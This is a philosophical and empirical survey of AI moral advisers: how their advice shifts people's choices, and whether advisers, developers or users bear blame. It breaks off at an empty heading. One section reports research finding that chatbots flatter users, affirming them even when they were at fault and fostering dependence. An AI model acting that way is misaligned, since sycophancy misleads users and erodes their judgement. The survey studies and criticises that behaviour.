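Unlike Firth's observer, who would give everyone the same verdict, Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser gives each user the verdict that follows from her own principles. Its "you ought to do this" means "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". A strict utilitarian's adviser would go by expected utility alone, and a religious person's might give it much less weight. Since few people could state their principles precisely enough for software to use, the adviser could ask them what they consider right in various situations and infer a set of rules from their answers. It would then recommend one option, or rank several by how well they comply with those rules, and the user would decide.

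The user has less control in this arrangement than it first appears. It looks like a good candidate for extended self-control in Nyholm's sense because the goals are her own, but the adviser's makers may interpret those goals differently. One of Giubilini and Savulescu's examples is a phone app that finds restaurants with "sustainable" food, by which its makers mean vegan or vegetarian dishes or meat from humanely raised animals. A user who thinks no meat is sustainable shares the app's stated value but disagrees with its makers about what satisfies it. Many moral disagreements are like this, as when nearly everyone on a hospital ward favours fairness but they disagree about who should get the last bed.

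Klincewicz objects that advice tied to the user's values leaves bad values unchanged. He imagines John, a white American whose racist upbringing has left him biased against Chinese people. John sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does not report it. John gives fairness and benevolence the maximum weight, so the adviser tells him to report the officer. Klincewicz expects John to ignore the advice, because he can tell himself that fairness does not really apply to people he regards as different. Klincewicz would prefer a system that argues with its users, using reasons from moral theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism. John could explain those reasons away too, but Klincewicz replies, in part, that people put undue trust in automated technology, so an argument from a machine may persuade someone who would resist it from a person. That might well work on John,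 but it would exploit a mistake, and a developer with worse values than Klincewicz's could exploit the same mistake.

### Advisers that ask questions

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) distinguishes two ways of learning from another person. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she takes his word, she defers to him. If he points at the window and she looks for herself, he inspires her to find out. She ends up with the same belief either way, but if she looks, it depends on her own eyes rather than on Rahij's reliability.

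They argue that a moral adviser should inspire. Someone who understands why an act is wrong, rather than merely accepting a verdict, can apply that understanding to cases the adviser never mentioned. They also hold that advice makes a person morally better only if it strengthens her motivation to do what is right for its own sake. A user who obeys a machine may behave well while she has it, but no better than before once it is gone.

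Landes and his co-authors think the most promising design is the Socratic adviser proposed by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers. The user brings a problem, the system replies with questions, and the user has to reach the verdict herself. This suits software of uncertain reliability, because a user can learn from a chatbot's question without trusting the chatbot. They illustrate this with an imagined running joke between Rahij and Sonja, a biologist, in which each tells the other that they messed up the statistics in their latest paper. One day the joke makes Sonja think back over her draft, and she realises she did make a mistake. She did not have to believe that Rahij knew anything about it.

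Learning by inspiration takes time and effort. Landes and colleagues accept that a person can learn this way only what her patience, knowledge and abilities allow, and a doctor with one bed and two patients may have very little time for questions. Questions can also steer people. The man who promised to share the care of his father and is tempted to back out could fairly be asked "What did you promise your sister?" or "How much longer can you keep this up?", but the two questions are likely to lead him to different conclusions. He would experience either conclusion as his own, which makes this kind of influence harder to notice than a recommendation.

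### Advice from several models at once

Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, built a system to address two weaknesses of advice from a single language model. The user cannot see the reasoning behind the advice, and the model may give a different judgement, with different reasons, when given the same dilemma twice.

Their system works through a dilemma in a fixed sequence of 20 steps, divided into four stages. It starts from an intuitive judgement, looks for principles that conflict with it, weighs the conflict, and arrives at a revised judgement that it can justify. The procedure draws on John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements until they fit together. The system uses five language models. Some explore principles or produce counterarguments, and others score the considerations for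 and against. The person gets a recommendation and a record of how the system reached it, and still has to decide.

Kim and Ahn compared four versions, from a single agent to the full system, and ran each 500 times. Versions that divided the reasoning among several models scored higher on how well they justified their advice and how well it matched ethical norms. But the system's own models did the scoring, so the result may partly reflect what language models tend to rate highly. Kim and Ahn say that the benefit to human users is still a hypothesis. A long record of arguments from five models might make a tired user more inclined to accept the recommendation without checking it, and only a test with people could show whether it does.

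### The general chatbot

A general chatbot has no list of weighted values and no fixed procedure. It relies on what the user chooses to tell it, which in a quarrel is usually one side of the story. It may respond with a verdict, a list of considerations, a few questions, or a draft of an angry message to the other person. A user can turn it into something like the Socratic adviser by asking it to respond only with questions, but the product does not require this.

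In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) observes that people often turn to chatbots for moral orientation, mostly quietly, although developers did not build them for that. He worries that the ethical assumptions behind the answers usually go unstated. For example, researchers have found that recent versions of ChatGPT give rather utilitarian answers. He also points out that good friends and teachers sometimes refuse to approve of a person's ideas, and that moral judgement develops through such resistance, which a chatbot that mostly agrees does not provide.

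Many young people already turn to AI for advice or serious conversation. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues (2025) cites one survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice, and another in which 30% of teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of with people.

### Does advice change the choice?

*What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff's (2026) doctoral dissertation in psychology, reviews some of the early experiments on ChatGPT as a moral adviser, which Sebastian Krügel and colleagues published in 2023. Participants' choices in moral dilemmas shifted towards the option ChatGPT recommended, whether or not it gave reasons, and telling them that the advice came from a chatbot did little to weaken the effect. At the time, ChatGPT could give opposite answers to the same dilemma depending on how the researchers framed it, so participants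 were following inconsistent advice. Wolff notes that newer models are more consistent. This makes their advice less arbitrary, but any slant in it will then favour the same side every time.

In other experiments, on honesty, Leib and colleagues gave some participants advice that encouraged cheating. According to Wolff, the advice made them cheat more, and the increase was the same whether an algorithm or people had written it, even when participants knew the source. These results are old by the standards of AI, but unlike most later work, the honesty experiments recorded what people did and not just what they said they would do.

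Wolff's four studies are the most systematic recent comparison of AI and human advice. The first had 1,168 participants, mostly German university students, who read nine short dilemmas and chose between two options in each. A control group received no advice, while the others read a few sentences that recommended one option and explained why. Half of the recommendations were meant to be utilitarian and half deontological, favouring a moral rule even if the outcome was worse. ChatGPT wrote all of them, but Wolff told one group that the advice came from an AI and another that it came from a human moral expert.

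Deontological advice worked equally well whether participants thought it came from an AI or a human. It raised the odds of the deontological choice (the chance of making it divided by the chance of not making it) by 75% when labelled as an AI's and by 78% when labelled as a human's. In Wolff's statistical model, that raises a typical participant's chance of choosing the deontological option in a typical dilemma from about 42% to about 56 or 57%. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect under either label.

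These effects are moderate. Wolff assigned the recommendations at random, so participants who ignored them would still have matched about half, and participants in both groups matched about 55%. The pooled result is also a little hard to interpret because two of the eight dilemmas in the analysis were deliberately non-moral, such as whether to take a train or a bus.

The failure of the utilitarian advice conflicts with Krügel's earlier results. Wolff suggests that the reasons given with the advice may have caused it to fail. Explaining why one person should die to save others draws attention to the killing, so readers may resist the advice more than they would a bare recommendation. This is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it because all of the advice came with reasons. If Wolff is right, transparency about an adviser's reasoning would help protect users by giving them something to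 object to.

The other three studies varied the setup. The second used twenty everyday dilemmas and found that both altruistic and selfish advice influenced people's decisions. The third gave participants advice from both an AI and a human. People mostly followed the advice when the two agreed, but when they disagreed, people decided based on the content of the advice and how helpful they found it, with no general preference for either source. In the fourth, participants made a decision before hearing advice. They often changed their minds when the advice opposed their first choice, particularly if they had made a utilitarian choice in a life-and-death dilemma. Labelling the adviser as human or AI made no meaningful difference in any of the four studies.

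In the first study, the "human" advice was ChatGPT's text under another name, so the comparison shows that the label hardly matters, not that AI and human advice are equally persuasive in ordinary life. A friend knows the person's history and may have to live with the consequences of the advice, while a chatbot is available at any hour and can answer every objection at length. These differences could make either one more influential, but the experiment removed them by using the same text for both.

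Some evidence also suggests that people respond differently to AI and human advisers when they have reason to distrust them. Krügel's *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* summarises online studies about recruitment, organ donation and criminal prosecution, in which an adviser told participants that the less ethical of two options was either acceptable or unacceptable. Participants again followed AI and human advice to a similar extent. But when the researchers added information that clearly disqualified the adviser, participants took it into account for a human and ignored it for an AI. The summary gives no figures, so the size of the difference is unclear. If the difference is real, the danger of AI advice may lie less in its average influence than in people continuing to follow it after learning that the adviser is unfit to give it.

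### A robot adviser in a military exercise

Most of these participants were deciding alone about imaginary strangers, on advice from a source they had never met. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to a working relationship. For three months, 62 American military cadets took part in command-and-control exercises with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The assistant was a robot with a human-like face for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

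At the end, each cadet faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians would result in about 6 million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers would result in about 4 million. The other three options were compromises between these. The cadets first chose without advice. They chose again after reading their assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths, and a third time after it recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, even if more soldiers died.

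After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answer (49%), as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48%). The typical answer moved one step along the five-point scale towards fewer total deaths. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer, 28 changed it again after the second recommendation, and 16 returned to their original answer. By the end, about two-thirds of all the cadets gave the answer they had started with, 19 were more protective of civilians than at first, and one was less so.

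The first recommendation therefore had a large immediate effect that mostly disappeared once the cadets heard the opposing advice. It is hard to say why, because the second recommendation was closer to most cadets' initial view and every cadet heard the two in the same order. The advice to minimise civilian deaths might have had a lasting effect if it had come first. No group of cadets chose three times without advice, so some of the change in their choices may come from being asked the same question again by researchers who plainly expected an effect.

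The figures for robot and human are nearly identical, but the groups were small, and a rough calculation puts the margin of error on the difference at about 26 percentage points either way. On its own, the study could not have ruled out a considerable advantage for one kind of adviser. Its result carries some weight because it agrees with what Wolff found in much larger samples.

### Does advice make people more certain?

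Advice can change a person's decision without making her more confident in it, or make her more confident in a decision she had already made. The second effect may matter more for an adviser that tends to agree with its users, because it leaves no visible change in the decision.

After each dilemma, participants in Wolff's first study rated how certain they were on a seven-point scale. Advice had no detectable effect on their certainty, whether the dilemma was easy or hard. Wolff also asked how easy the decision felt and how responsible they felt for it, but he reports the results inconsistently. According to his figures, advice made hard dilemmas feel harder, but in the discussion he says it made them feel easier. There is a similar inconsistency in his report that advice reduced people's sense of responsibility in easy dilemmas. Neither result should be given much weight until it is replicated.

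Flattery has a clearer effect. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with its users too readily or praises them without good cause. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions were deceptive or illegal. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a typical case. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins and asked whether this was wrong. The top-voted human answer said that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's "commendable" intention to clean up and blamed the park.

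According to the preprint version, the researchers took 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the models told the writer in 51% of these cases that they were not at fault. A forum vote does not prove wrongdoing, and these votes probably reflect American norms, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Still, it would be surprising if the forum had wrongly blamed the writer in about half of the cases.

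The researchers then measured how flattering answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the human consensus that they were in the wrong. In another, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to flatter about as often as commercial models do, and the other not to flatter.

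| Flattering compared with non-flattering AI (ratings from 1 to 7) | Imagined conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they had already made up their minds. But the live conversations are much closer to how people use chatbots, and a shift of a full point after one short chat is not trivial. The effects barely changed when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they do not seem limited to gullible or vulnerable users. The published version, which covers three experiments and 2,405 participants, reports the same pattern.

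Two features of the design limit what these comparisons show. Everyone in them talked to or read responses from either a flattering or a non-flattering AI, so the gap between the two groups could arise partly because the non-flattering AI made people humbler. If so, an adviser willing to disagree can do users some good. The researchers also recorded what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. People who tell a researcher they will not apologise may feel differently when they next see the friend.

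Wolff's result is compatible with this one. His participants had no personal stake in the dilemmas, and the texts they read argued for an option without commenting on the reader. Being sure which of two options is better also differs from being sure that one has behaved well. Flattery affects the second kind of certainty, apparently by narrowing what the person thinks about. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering model mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to raise their point of view.

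### Do people notice the influence?

Advice can change a choice openly, as when a person hears a good argument and accepts it. It is more troubling when advice changes her choice but she would deny that it influenced her. The clearest evidence for this again comes from Krügel and colleagues' 2023 experiments. Wolff reports that participants systematically underestimated how much ChatGPT's advice had affected them. People are generally poor judges of what influences them, so this may not be specific to AI. Still, a user's assurance that she "only asked for a second opinion" is weak evidence that she decided for herself.

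The cadets' written explanations support the same conclusion, though less decisively. Almost half of the cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation, yet no more than 8% of the explanations at either stage said, in effect, that the cadet was simply following the assistant. More often they cited the number of deaths or the duty to protect civilians. Several cadets in the robot group were openly dismissive, and one wrote that they did "not trust the morals of a computer". Tossell and colleagues conclude that the advice changed how the cadets weighed moral considerations rather than making them obey blindly.

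That may be right, but the explanations fit two possibilities. Some cadets may have understood the argument for minimising deaths and found it convincing, in which case the robot did what a good colleague does. Others may have been swayed by the recommendation itself and then looked for a respectable reason. A cadet might be unable to tell which had happened. The difference matters for responsibility because the cadet clearly has guidance control only in the first case.

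Flattery is also hard to notice because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, personal questions have no agreed correct answer against which a user could check the reply. A flattering model may even contradict the user. If she writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the model assures her that she did not, it has disagreed with her while telling her what she wanted to hear. Any one such reply could be fair. The bias becomes visible only over many conversations, which a developer is far better placed to see than a user.

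People's own assessments of the answers gave them no warning either. In both experiments, participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than the others, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to consult it again. Telling users that their adviser is an AI would not correct this, because they already know that and lack any indication of which way its advice is biased.

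### What a single dilemma leaves out

Almost all of this evidence comes from single sittings. Even in the military study, cadets spent most of their three months with the assistant on intelligence and targets, and the moral advice came in a few sentences at the end. The study had no comparison group of cadets who had just met their assistant, so it cannot show whether the three months made cadets easier or harder to persuade.

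Long use could weaken or strengthen an adviser's influence. People might learn where it is unreliable and discount what it says. Or they might consult it earlier and earlier in their thinking, until they seldom form their own view first. An experiment that records a decision before offering advice would miss this shift, because it makes everyone decide first. People who rarely practise moral judgement may also get worse at it.

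Users who prefer a flattering model will probably return to it more often, and developers who train their models on users' ratings will make them even more flattering. A developer that corrected this might lose customers to one that did not. Cheng and colleagues measured only the first of these effects, and only by users' stated intention to return. The rest is a reasonable prediction, but developers who know about the problem can measure flattery and train their models to avoid it.

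Finally, experiments that compare one piece of AI advice with one piece of human advice do not measure how many people each adviser reaches. A friend whose advice is slightly self-serving affects only the few people who ask him, and other friends will be biased in other directions. A widely used chatbot with the same influence in each conversation could push millions of people the same way.

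## Whether the adviser itself can be held responsible

An adviser that changes what a person does is one of the causes of what happens next, but that does not make it blameworthy. A signpost that points a driver the wrong way is not to blame either. Unlike a signpost, though, a chatbot can produce advice that includes reasons and judgments about which course of action is fairer. Someone who acts badly on that advice may feel that the chatbot deserves some of the blame. Whether that could ever be right depends on what properties an adviser needs to be blameworthy.

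### The Moral Responsibility Test

In 2022 a group of philosophers at the University of Bucharest proposed a Moral Responsibility Test and applied it to artificial moral advisers. They took its conditions from Aristotle, who held that people deserve praise or blame only for what they do voluntarily and after deliberation. An act is involuntary if an outside force causes it, as when the wind carries a ship and its crew. It is also involuntary if the person could not have known what they were doing, as when someone hands a friend a drink that happens to be poisoned. Threats can also excuse a person, within limits. Deliberation matters because children and animals can act without it.

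In the group's wording, a responsible agent must meet four conditions:

- Causation: it brings about an outcome through an action or omission that it started and controlled.
- Freedom: it acts on its own will and intention, without physical or psychological coercion.
- Knowledge: it knows the relevant details of the situation.
- Deliberation: it can judge the moral significance of what it does in relation to a purpose.

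Causation and freedom make something an agent, and knowledge and deliberation make it a moral agent. The first pair roughly matches the control condition, and the second the epistemic condition. The group takes them in this order because nothing can act rightly or wrongly unless it can act. It complains that debates about AI often skip straight to whether a machine can reason about morality. An agent can meet the conditions to different degrees, and the group gives no formula for how much is enough.

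Their example adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If the doctors do nothing, Zack will die and his organs will save three people. If they intervene, he may live another ten years with a low quality of life. Adam installs an adviser modelled on Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal and follows its suggestion. The group concludes that the adviser meets none of the four conditions. Their reasons also apply, some better than others, to the software that ranked two patients for the last intensive-care bed.

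On causation, the group argues that Adam set the purpose, chose to use the app and finally acted, so the app was only his instrument. Likewise, the hospital bought the ranking software and the doctor gave away the bed. But who acts last cannot be decisive, because people readily blame a human consultant for reckless advice even though someone else acts on it. The group replies that a human consultant has purposes of her own. That is a better reason for treating the two differently, since the ranking software clearly has no purposes of its own.

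Their argument that an adviser is not free is less convincing. They say that humans choose its goals, and that its training data and the user's preferences limit what it can recommend. They think this makes it more like a voter who faces a death threat than one who reads an article praising a candidate. But the threat makes that voter act against her own wishes, and the ranking software has no wishes to override. The adviser fails the freedom condition for the simpler reason that it has no will.

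Others think that being designed is enough to rule out responsibility. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä compare a designed machine to a manipulated person. A reply to them argues that designed agents could be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. This seems right if guidance control is enough for responsibility, because a designed process can still respond to reasons, and people do not choose their upbringing either. The ranking software would still lack guidance control, but because no moral objection to its weighting could change its ranking, not because somebody designed it.

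Lack of knowledge is the adviser's least damaging failure. The group does not expect a moral agent to know everything, only what it could reasonably know in the circumstances. A human adviser uses her own experience to work out what to ask, while Adam's app would miss important facts about Zack's life unless somebody volunteered them or its designers had programmed it to ask. The software on the ward might similarly fail to detect that a patient's notes were out of date, but the doctor could miss that too. People who lack a fact may have an excuse for one decision, but they are still responsible agents.

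The software fails most clearly on deliberation. According to the group, moral deliberation takes experience and practical wisdom because nobody can apply general rules mechanically to particular cases. The ranking software does apply a rule mechanically, and it cannot consider whether its weights are right.

The test therefore implies, as most people would expect, that the software is not to blame for the second patient's death. The group also infers that users who follow such advice remain fully responsible for what they do, which is a separate and more doubtful claim.

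### Does the verdict hold for the language models of 2026?

Parts of the group's argument no longer hold up well. The group wrote before the release of ChatGPT and treated advisers as hypothetical. Since then, general chatbots have become common sources of moral advice, and Kim and Ahn have built an adviser designed for that purpose.

The argument about knowledge has weakened most. If Adam mentions the coma, a chatbot can ask what his father said about organ donation, even if nobody wrote that question in advance. It cannot visit the hospital or hear his mother's version, but a friend advising Adam by telephone has the same limits.

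Some machines now carry out research tasks, which also makes it harder to say that machines never start anything. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* distinguishes causal agency, the capacity to make things happen, from moral agency, the capacity to act on moral choices. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop has causal agency but not yet moral agency, and the paper puts AI research agents in the same position. By that standard, an adviser would not become blameworthy just by acting more independently.

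A general chatbot is freer than Adam's app was, because it does not have to follow the user's values and can tell him that he is wrong. It may have values of its own, but a developer can release a new version that gives the opposite advice without having to persuade the old one of anything. Other people also shape a human adviser's values, but they usually have to do so through her own experience and judgement.

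The most difficult question is whether a chatbot deliberates or only produces text that looks like deliberation. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a paper on AI in medical care, argues that language models merely mimic rational thinking. It adopts Pellegrino's view that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. Some philosophers who think artificial moral agents are possible hold that an agent must have intentions, be autonomous and respond to moral reasons, but need not be conscious.

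Researchers can at least partly test whether an adviser responds to reasons. An adviser that deliberates should change its verdict when a morally relevant fact changes, and keep it when only the wording changes. The version of ChatGPT that Krügel and colleagues used gave different verdicts when only the wording changed. Newer models are more consistent, but this doesn't show that they deliberate, since a model with a fixed slant would also be consistent.

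The group's verdict probably still holds in 2026, but it has less support. It now depends mainly on whether the models have a will of their own and understand the reasons they give. Someone who thinks responding to moral reasons is enough for responsibility, even without consciousness or a life history, could reasonably treat the verdict as provisional.

### Accounts that require less

The test assumes that blame is appropriate only if the agent deserves it. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* calls this the merit-based approach and contrasts it with a consequence-based one, under which blame is appropriate if it is likely to have the desired effect on the agent's actions and dispositions. Functionalist accounts of responsibility also tend to require less, because they depend on what an agent can do and how it responds, not on what it is like inside. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent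 Autonomous Systems* discusses such an approach and notes that a growing number of philosophers and scientists question the role of free will in moral responsibility.

Companies are the best precedent for holding an artificial adviser responsible. Courtenage (2023) observes in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that people generally think companies can be responsible for what they do, although they are not human. He asks whether the same could be true of intelligent machines. Christian List, who also works on group agents, argues that AI systems which need little or no human input while in use are "new loci of agency".

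Companies show that an agent can be responsible without having feelings of its own. But a company contains people who can understand a complaint, apologise, change a policy and pay compensation. An artificial adviser contains no such people. Those who could do these things work for its developer or for the hospital, so it seems to make more sense to direct complaints to them.

The consequence-based approach has the same difficulty. If Adam tells a chatbot that its advice was terrible, it may apologise and recommend something else, but this change may not last beyond the conversation. If his complaint reaches the developer, the company may retrain the model, but then the blame will have had its desired effect by influencing the company. Similarly, shouting at the screen on the ward would achieve nothing, but a complaint to the manufacturer might get the weighting changed.

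In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) tries to show how people could hold AI systems responsible without first proving that they are full moral agents. He starts from the many ways people already hold each other responsible. On his account, human attitudes and interactions within the moral community matter more than a machine's appearance. He mentions that the law fines companies even though a company is unlikely to respond as a person would, and suggests that corrective sanctions could contribute to an AI system's moral development. He grants that this kind of responsibility falls short of the robust kind people ascribe to each other, and that sanctions are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

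This position is coherent, and it may describe how people will come to treat advisers. But the second patient's family would want more from a responsible party. Even if they accepted that an engineer had "corrected" the software, they would still want to know why it had ranked the patients as it did and who had thought that acceptable.

### What is blame for?

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, assumes that AI systems cannot deserve blame but asks how much that matters. She reviews several theories of what blame does. It may deter people from doing wrong, make them more sensitive to moral reasons, or be a way to tell them that they owe others more regard or to protest against the attitude behind what they did. She reduces these to two main aims: to encourage responsible behaviour and so prevent harm, and to get people to repair the harm they have done.

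Blame often serves these aims badly. People may keep a promise to avoid criticism rather than because breaking it would hurt someone. Wrongdoers who are poor or in prison may be unable to make amends, and then face more blame for failing to. Gogoshin cites the philosopher Bruce Waller's example of Toyota, which used to punish workers for mistakes on the assembly line. Workers hid small faults until they became serious. When the company began to treat reporting faults as a contribution and looked for their causes in the whole process, its cars improved. Waller reports a similar improvement in air traffic control.

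These stories are a good argument for learning from errors in the ward's software, but they are not controlled comparisons, and Toyota presumably changed other things as well. The analogy is also limited because doctors may disagree about whether a ranking was a mistake, whereas people on an assembly line generally agree on what counts as a defect.

Gogoshin proposes that the people with a legitimate stake in a system should take control of it before anyone uses it. They would need to know how it works, how often it goes wrong and how badly, and to consent to its use on moral grounds. Their consent would depend on how necessary the system's role is and how far it serves the public. She leaves open exactly who counts as a stakeholder.

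This addresses the central fault in the intensive-care case better than blaming anyone would, since the weighting would have come up before the first patient arrived. It does less for the second patient's family, because a promise to improve the system does not explain to them what happened. A rule against blame would also benefit a company that had deliberately hidden the weighting. So Gogoshin may be right that society does not need advisers to be blameworthy, but it may still need to blame the people behind them.

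### Do the makers escape if people blame the machine?

Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent is dangerous because it makes people forget that companies with their own interests built it. The more people humanise these systems, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility. He also objects to everyday talk of models that "learn" or "hallucinate".

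*It's the AI's fault, not mine* explains why AI is a convenient target for blame. Blaming a person may expose them to punishment or criticism, and they may be innocent. Blaming an AI carries neither risk, and earlier research found that people tend to do so when it suits their interests. *Excuses, excuses* describes a related problem among AI developers. They are central to the industry, yet the market treats them as marginal moral agents and has allowed them not to think about their own responsibilities.

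In principle, blaming the adviser need not make anyone else less responsible. Michael Zimmerman wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie", and two people who plan a robbery together can both be fully to blame for it. Wasserziehr's concern is more that, in practice, people who have found one culprit may stop looking for others. This is a reason to be wary of Tigard's limited responsibility, even if the idea is coherent, because the public could easily mistake it for full responsibility.

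Calling an adviser "only a tool" can also protect its developers. A company that does so may hope that all the blame will fall on the doctor who used it. Refusing to blame the machine helps only if people then ask who built it, who chose its values and who knew about them.

### A dilemma about blame and control

Together, the Bucharest test and Arvan's argument suggest that no company can sell an adviser that is both completely under human control and able to take the blame when things go wrong, although this conclusion is in neither of them. To pass the test, an adviser would need purposes and a will of its own, and the ability to reflect on moral questions. It would then be close to Arvan's human-like agents, which would plausibly be persons, so complete human control over it would be wrong. An adviser that humans may control completely would fail the test, at least on freedom, so it could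 not take the blame from the people who make and use it.

The inference is too strong, because an adviser might deserve blame without deserving freedom. The test concerns moral agency, while a claim to freedom depends on whether the machine has interests. If responsibility does not require consciousness, an adviser might pass the test and yet have no interests that human control could harm. Companies are a close example, since people blame them but few think that strict regulation wrongs a company in the way that enslavement wrongs a person. The dilemma therefore applies only if whatever enabled an adviser to pass the test would also give it interests. That is plausible for a machine built to resemble a human mind, but far from certain for others.

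Control also comes in degrees. A junior doctor works under supervision, follows protocols and can lose her licence, but she is still responsible for her decisions. An adviser that can be held responsible could presumably work under similar restrictions. But if it were a person, it could not accept the control developers have over current models, which includes rewriting their values without consent.

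The other half of the dilemma also needs correcting, because an adviser that deserves no blame can still reduce someone else's. A nurse who misses a fever because of a faulty thermometer may have a good excuse, although nobody blames the thermometer. Similarly, the hidden weighting might partly excuse the doctor. Some of the blame she escapes may belong to the company that hid the weighting, or to nobody, but it does not pass to the software.

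These corrections narrow the dilemma. If an adviser were enough like a person to deserve blame, its developer could not have the right to control it completely. If the developer does have that right because the adviser is a mere tool, the adviser cannot be responsible for anything, though it may sometimes give its user an excuse. Current advisers are probably mere tools, so a developer that blames its own chatbot is probably blaming something that cannot be responsible.

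### Whom people actually blame

Experiments show that people also blame agents that would fail the Bucharest test. Hanson, Starr and colleagues asked 555 people to judge robot and human moral advisers. Participants blamed advisers for recommending a decision about as much as they would have for making it. This is surprising if the person who makes the final decision is supposed to bear most of the responsibility. A second experiment, with 1,326 participants, added a human or robot who decided whether to follow the advice. The result for advisers was the same, and participants also penalised decision-makers for ignoring moral advice, especially robots that ignored humans.

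Judgements like these cost participants nothing. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) measured how much people would pay to punish someone. They first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 points while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, some of these people read advice, written by either GPT-4 or a human, that recommended either the selfish or the generous option.

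A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged every combination of advice and choice. For each one, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker. The judges knew who or what had written the advice and which option it recommended, but did not read the advice itself. Selfish decision-makers who had received no advice were given an average of 5.41 points of punishment. The averages for those who had received advice were as follows:

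| Points spent on punishing a selfish choice | AI advice | Human advice |
|---|---|---|
| After advice to be selfish | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| After advice to be generous | 6.03 | 6.21 |

Selfish advice reduced the decision-maker's punishment by about a fifth, and it made no detectable difference whether an AI or a human had written it. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about half a point. Participants seem to have treated bad advice as a partial excuse even when it came from a machine. They could not punish the adviser, so the punishment the decision-maker escaped did not fall on anyone else.

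Leib and colleagues also asked participants to divide responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When a selfish person had followed selfish advice, participants gave an average rating of 36 for an AI adviser and 38 for a human one. They put slightly more responsibility on a human adviser but did not punish the person who followed the advice any less. The gap is small and the analysis was exploratory, so it needs replication. The language model's share of the responsibility, over a third, is more striking than the gap.

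The scale may have encouraged this. Participants had to divide a fixed amount of responsibility between two parties, and the company that made the AI was not one of them. Someone who thought the company was partly at fault could express this only by moving the slider towards the AI. The experiment therefore shows that people do not hold the person who made the choice solely responsible, but it does not show that they consider a language model a moral agent.

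How human a system seems may also affect how much blame it gets. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI more if they see it as having a mind. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, surveyed 758 people who read moral dilemmas relevant to young adults and imagined asking a chatbot for advice. Those who saw the chatbot as more human-like or alive tended to see it as acting on its own intentions, and those who thought it had its own intentions were more likely to think it could tell right from wrong. Likeable and intelligent chatbots also seemed more moral, but not more independent.

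The survey measured all the impressions at once, so it cannot show which came first. A person who already trusts chatbots on moral questions might rate them highly on every scale. The survey also had no questions about blame. Still, the two results together suggest that a developer could make its adviser seem more trustworthy, and shift more of the blame onto it, just by giving it a warmer and more lifelike manner. If so, Wasserziehr's concern would apply to product design as well as to language.

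### Why blaming an adviser does not make it blameworthy

These findings do not settle who deserves blame, because people's judgements respond to things that have nothing to do with whether blame is deserved. A friendlier voice does not give an adviser any control over its actions or any understanding of morality, and an adviser is not guilty just because blaming it is convenient. Similar doubts apply to judgements about humans. Gogoshin cites studies in which people held someone responsible for a vicious act even though they believed that earlier causes had determined it.

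In the experiment on selfish choices, for example, participants spent about 2.2 points on punishing people who had given to the charity against advice to be selfish, compared with 1.9 points for people who had given without any advice. The difference is small, but statistically significant for human advice. Yet it is hard to see why someone should lose money for rejecting bad advice and being generous.

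On some theories, how people blame others matters to who is responsible. Philosophers influenced by P. F. Strawson hold that being responsible just means being a fitting target for other people's resentment. But even on that view, a majority can be wrong about who is a fitting target. A survey of what people resent shows which reactions a theory has to explain or correct.

Leib and colleagues point out that the public's beliefs about blame matter because members of the public serve on juries and new laws need their support. These beliefs also affect people who expect to be blamed. A doctor deciding whether to overrule the software may consider how others will judge her if her patient dies. If Hanson and colleagues' finding applies in hospitals, she could face more blame for rejecting the ranking after careful thought than for accepting it without thinking.

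## Whether the person who follows the advice stays responsible

The Bucharest philosophers who proposed the Moral Responsibility Test conclude that people who act on an artificial adviser's suggestions are fully responsible for what they do, and that good advice can even increase their responsibility. This view is attractive because it rules out the excuse that "the machine told me to", but it relies on an often false assumption about how people use advice.

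### The argument for full responsibility

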